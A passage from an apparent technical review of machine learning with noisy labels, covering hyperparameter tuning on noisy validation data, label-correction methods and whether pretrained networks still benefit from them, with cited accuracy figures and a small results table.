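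In *crowd-hpo*, Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025) studied hyperparameter tuning for methods that learn from several annotators' labels. Of 15 earlier studies, only two tuned every method on every dataset, and none tuned systematically on noisy labels. Tuning can change how methods rank. On one text dataset, the method that ranked first at default settings came fifth after tuning on clean labels, and the one that had ranked ninth came first.

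These methods differ in what they assume. Li, Socher and Hoi used a small validation set to choose the weight of DivideMix's unlabelled loss. Early Cutting needs the noise rate, as Co-teaching does, because it keeps a share of the data equal to one minus that rate. Zhang and Sabuncu, and Yuan and colleagues, used validation data with noisy labels, which is closer to real use.

Noisy validation labels can be good enough for choosing the best classifier. In *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) prove that if the correct label is the most common one in every class, the most accurate classifier on noisy labels is also the most accurate on clean ones. For example, with 40% symmetric noise, a perfect classifier would be expected to agree with 60% of the labels, and no other classifier would be expected to agree with more.

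However, label noise shrinks the measured differences in accuracy. With ten classes, a correct prediction matches the noisy label 60% of the time and a wrong one about 4.4% of the time, so a one-point difference in true accuracy appears as only 0.56 points. With 5,000 validation images, the bound that Wang and colleagues use guarantees, with 95% probability, that measured accuracy is within about 1.9 points of its expected value. A noisy validation set of that size is therefore enough to rule out bad settings but not to choose reliably between good ones. The theorem also doesn't cover classes such as "pine tree" in CIFAR-100N, where the most common human label is wrong.

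Wang and colleagues use the same idea to correct training labels. They split the noisy data in two, fit a linear classifier to a network's features on one part, and adjust that part's labels so that the classifier better predicts the other part's noisy labels. Repeating this with new splits gave 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise.

Other methods need some clean labels for training. In *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels*, Lin, Liu and Zhou (2026) keep clean labels for 5,000 of CIFAR's 50,000 training images and use them to train a small network that corrects the other labels. Comparing such a method with one that has only noisy labels is unfair, because clean labels improve accuracy considerably. On Clothing1M, Patrini and colleagues reached 69.8% accuracy with forward correction on a million noisy labels, and 75.2% with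 50,000 clean labels alone. Training on the noisy labels first and then on the clean ones gave 80.4%.

### Whether pretrained networks still need these methods

Most of the experiments above train networks from random weights, but many people now start from a pretrained network. Its features already group similar pictures together, so a few epochs of training can be enough, and it may learn the task before it memorises many wrong labels.

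In *LiNC*, Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg (2026) fine-tuned only the last block and classifier of a small Vision Transformer, pretrained on ImageNet, on ten medical image datasets. Their correction method gives each image a trust value $\alpha$ and trains towards a mixture of the given label, with weight $\alpha$, and the network's prediction, with weight $1-\alpha$. Trust falls when the loss on the given label is higher than the entropy of the prediction. If the network gives one class 90% and another 10%, the entropy is 0.33. Trust rises if the label is the first class, where the loss is 0.11, and falls if it is the second, where the loss is 2.3.

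After five epochs, a mixture model sorts the trust values into three groups, and the method later replaces labels only in the lowest group. With only two groups, clean and noisy, it changed many correct labels on borderline images. The middle group keeps the method from relabelling some hard and ambiguous examples.

These are the average test accuracies over the ten datasets with 50% symmetric noise:

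| Training | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.9% | 58.8% |
| With label correction | 83.8% | 80.2% |

If training stops at the best epoch, the correction adds about two points of accuracy on average and changes accuracy by less than one point on six of the ten datasets. If training runs all 70 epochs, it adds 21 points. So pretrained features did not prevent memorisation, even with most of the network frozen, but they made early stopping almost as good as correcting the labels. Moturu and colleagues picked the best epoch by test accuracy, so a real user would do somewhat worse in both rows.

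That agrees with the label-swap experiments, in which pretrained networks had fitted nearly all their wrong labels after 40 epochs. Patrini and colleagues' ResNet-50 also started from ImageNet weights, and forward correction improved it by only 0.9 points on Clothing1M, a dataset with real labelling errors.

Better pretraining does not necessarily make a model more robust to wrong labels. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of pretraining for classifying chest X-rays, using 816,183 images. DINOv3, which Meta trained on unlabelled photographs, was the most accurate starting point for adult X-rays at 512 × 512 pixels. When they corrupted up to 40% of the training labels, the results did not support the simple explanation that DINOv3 did better because it was more robust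 to label noise.
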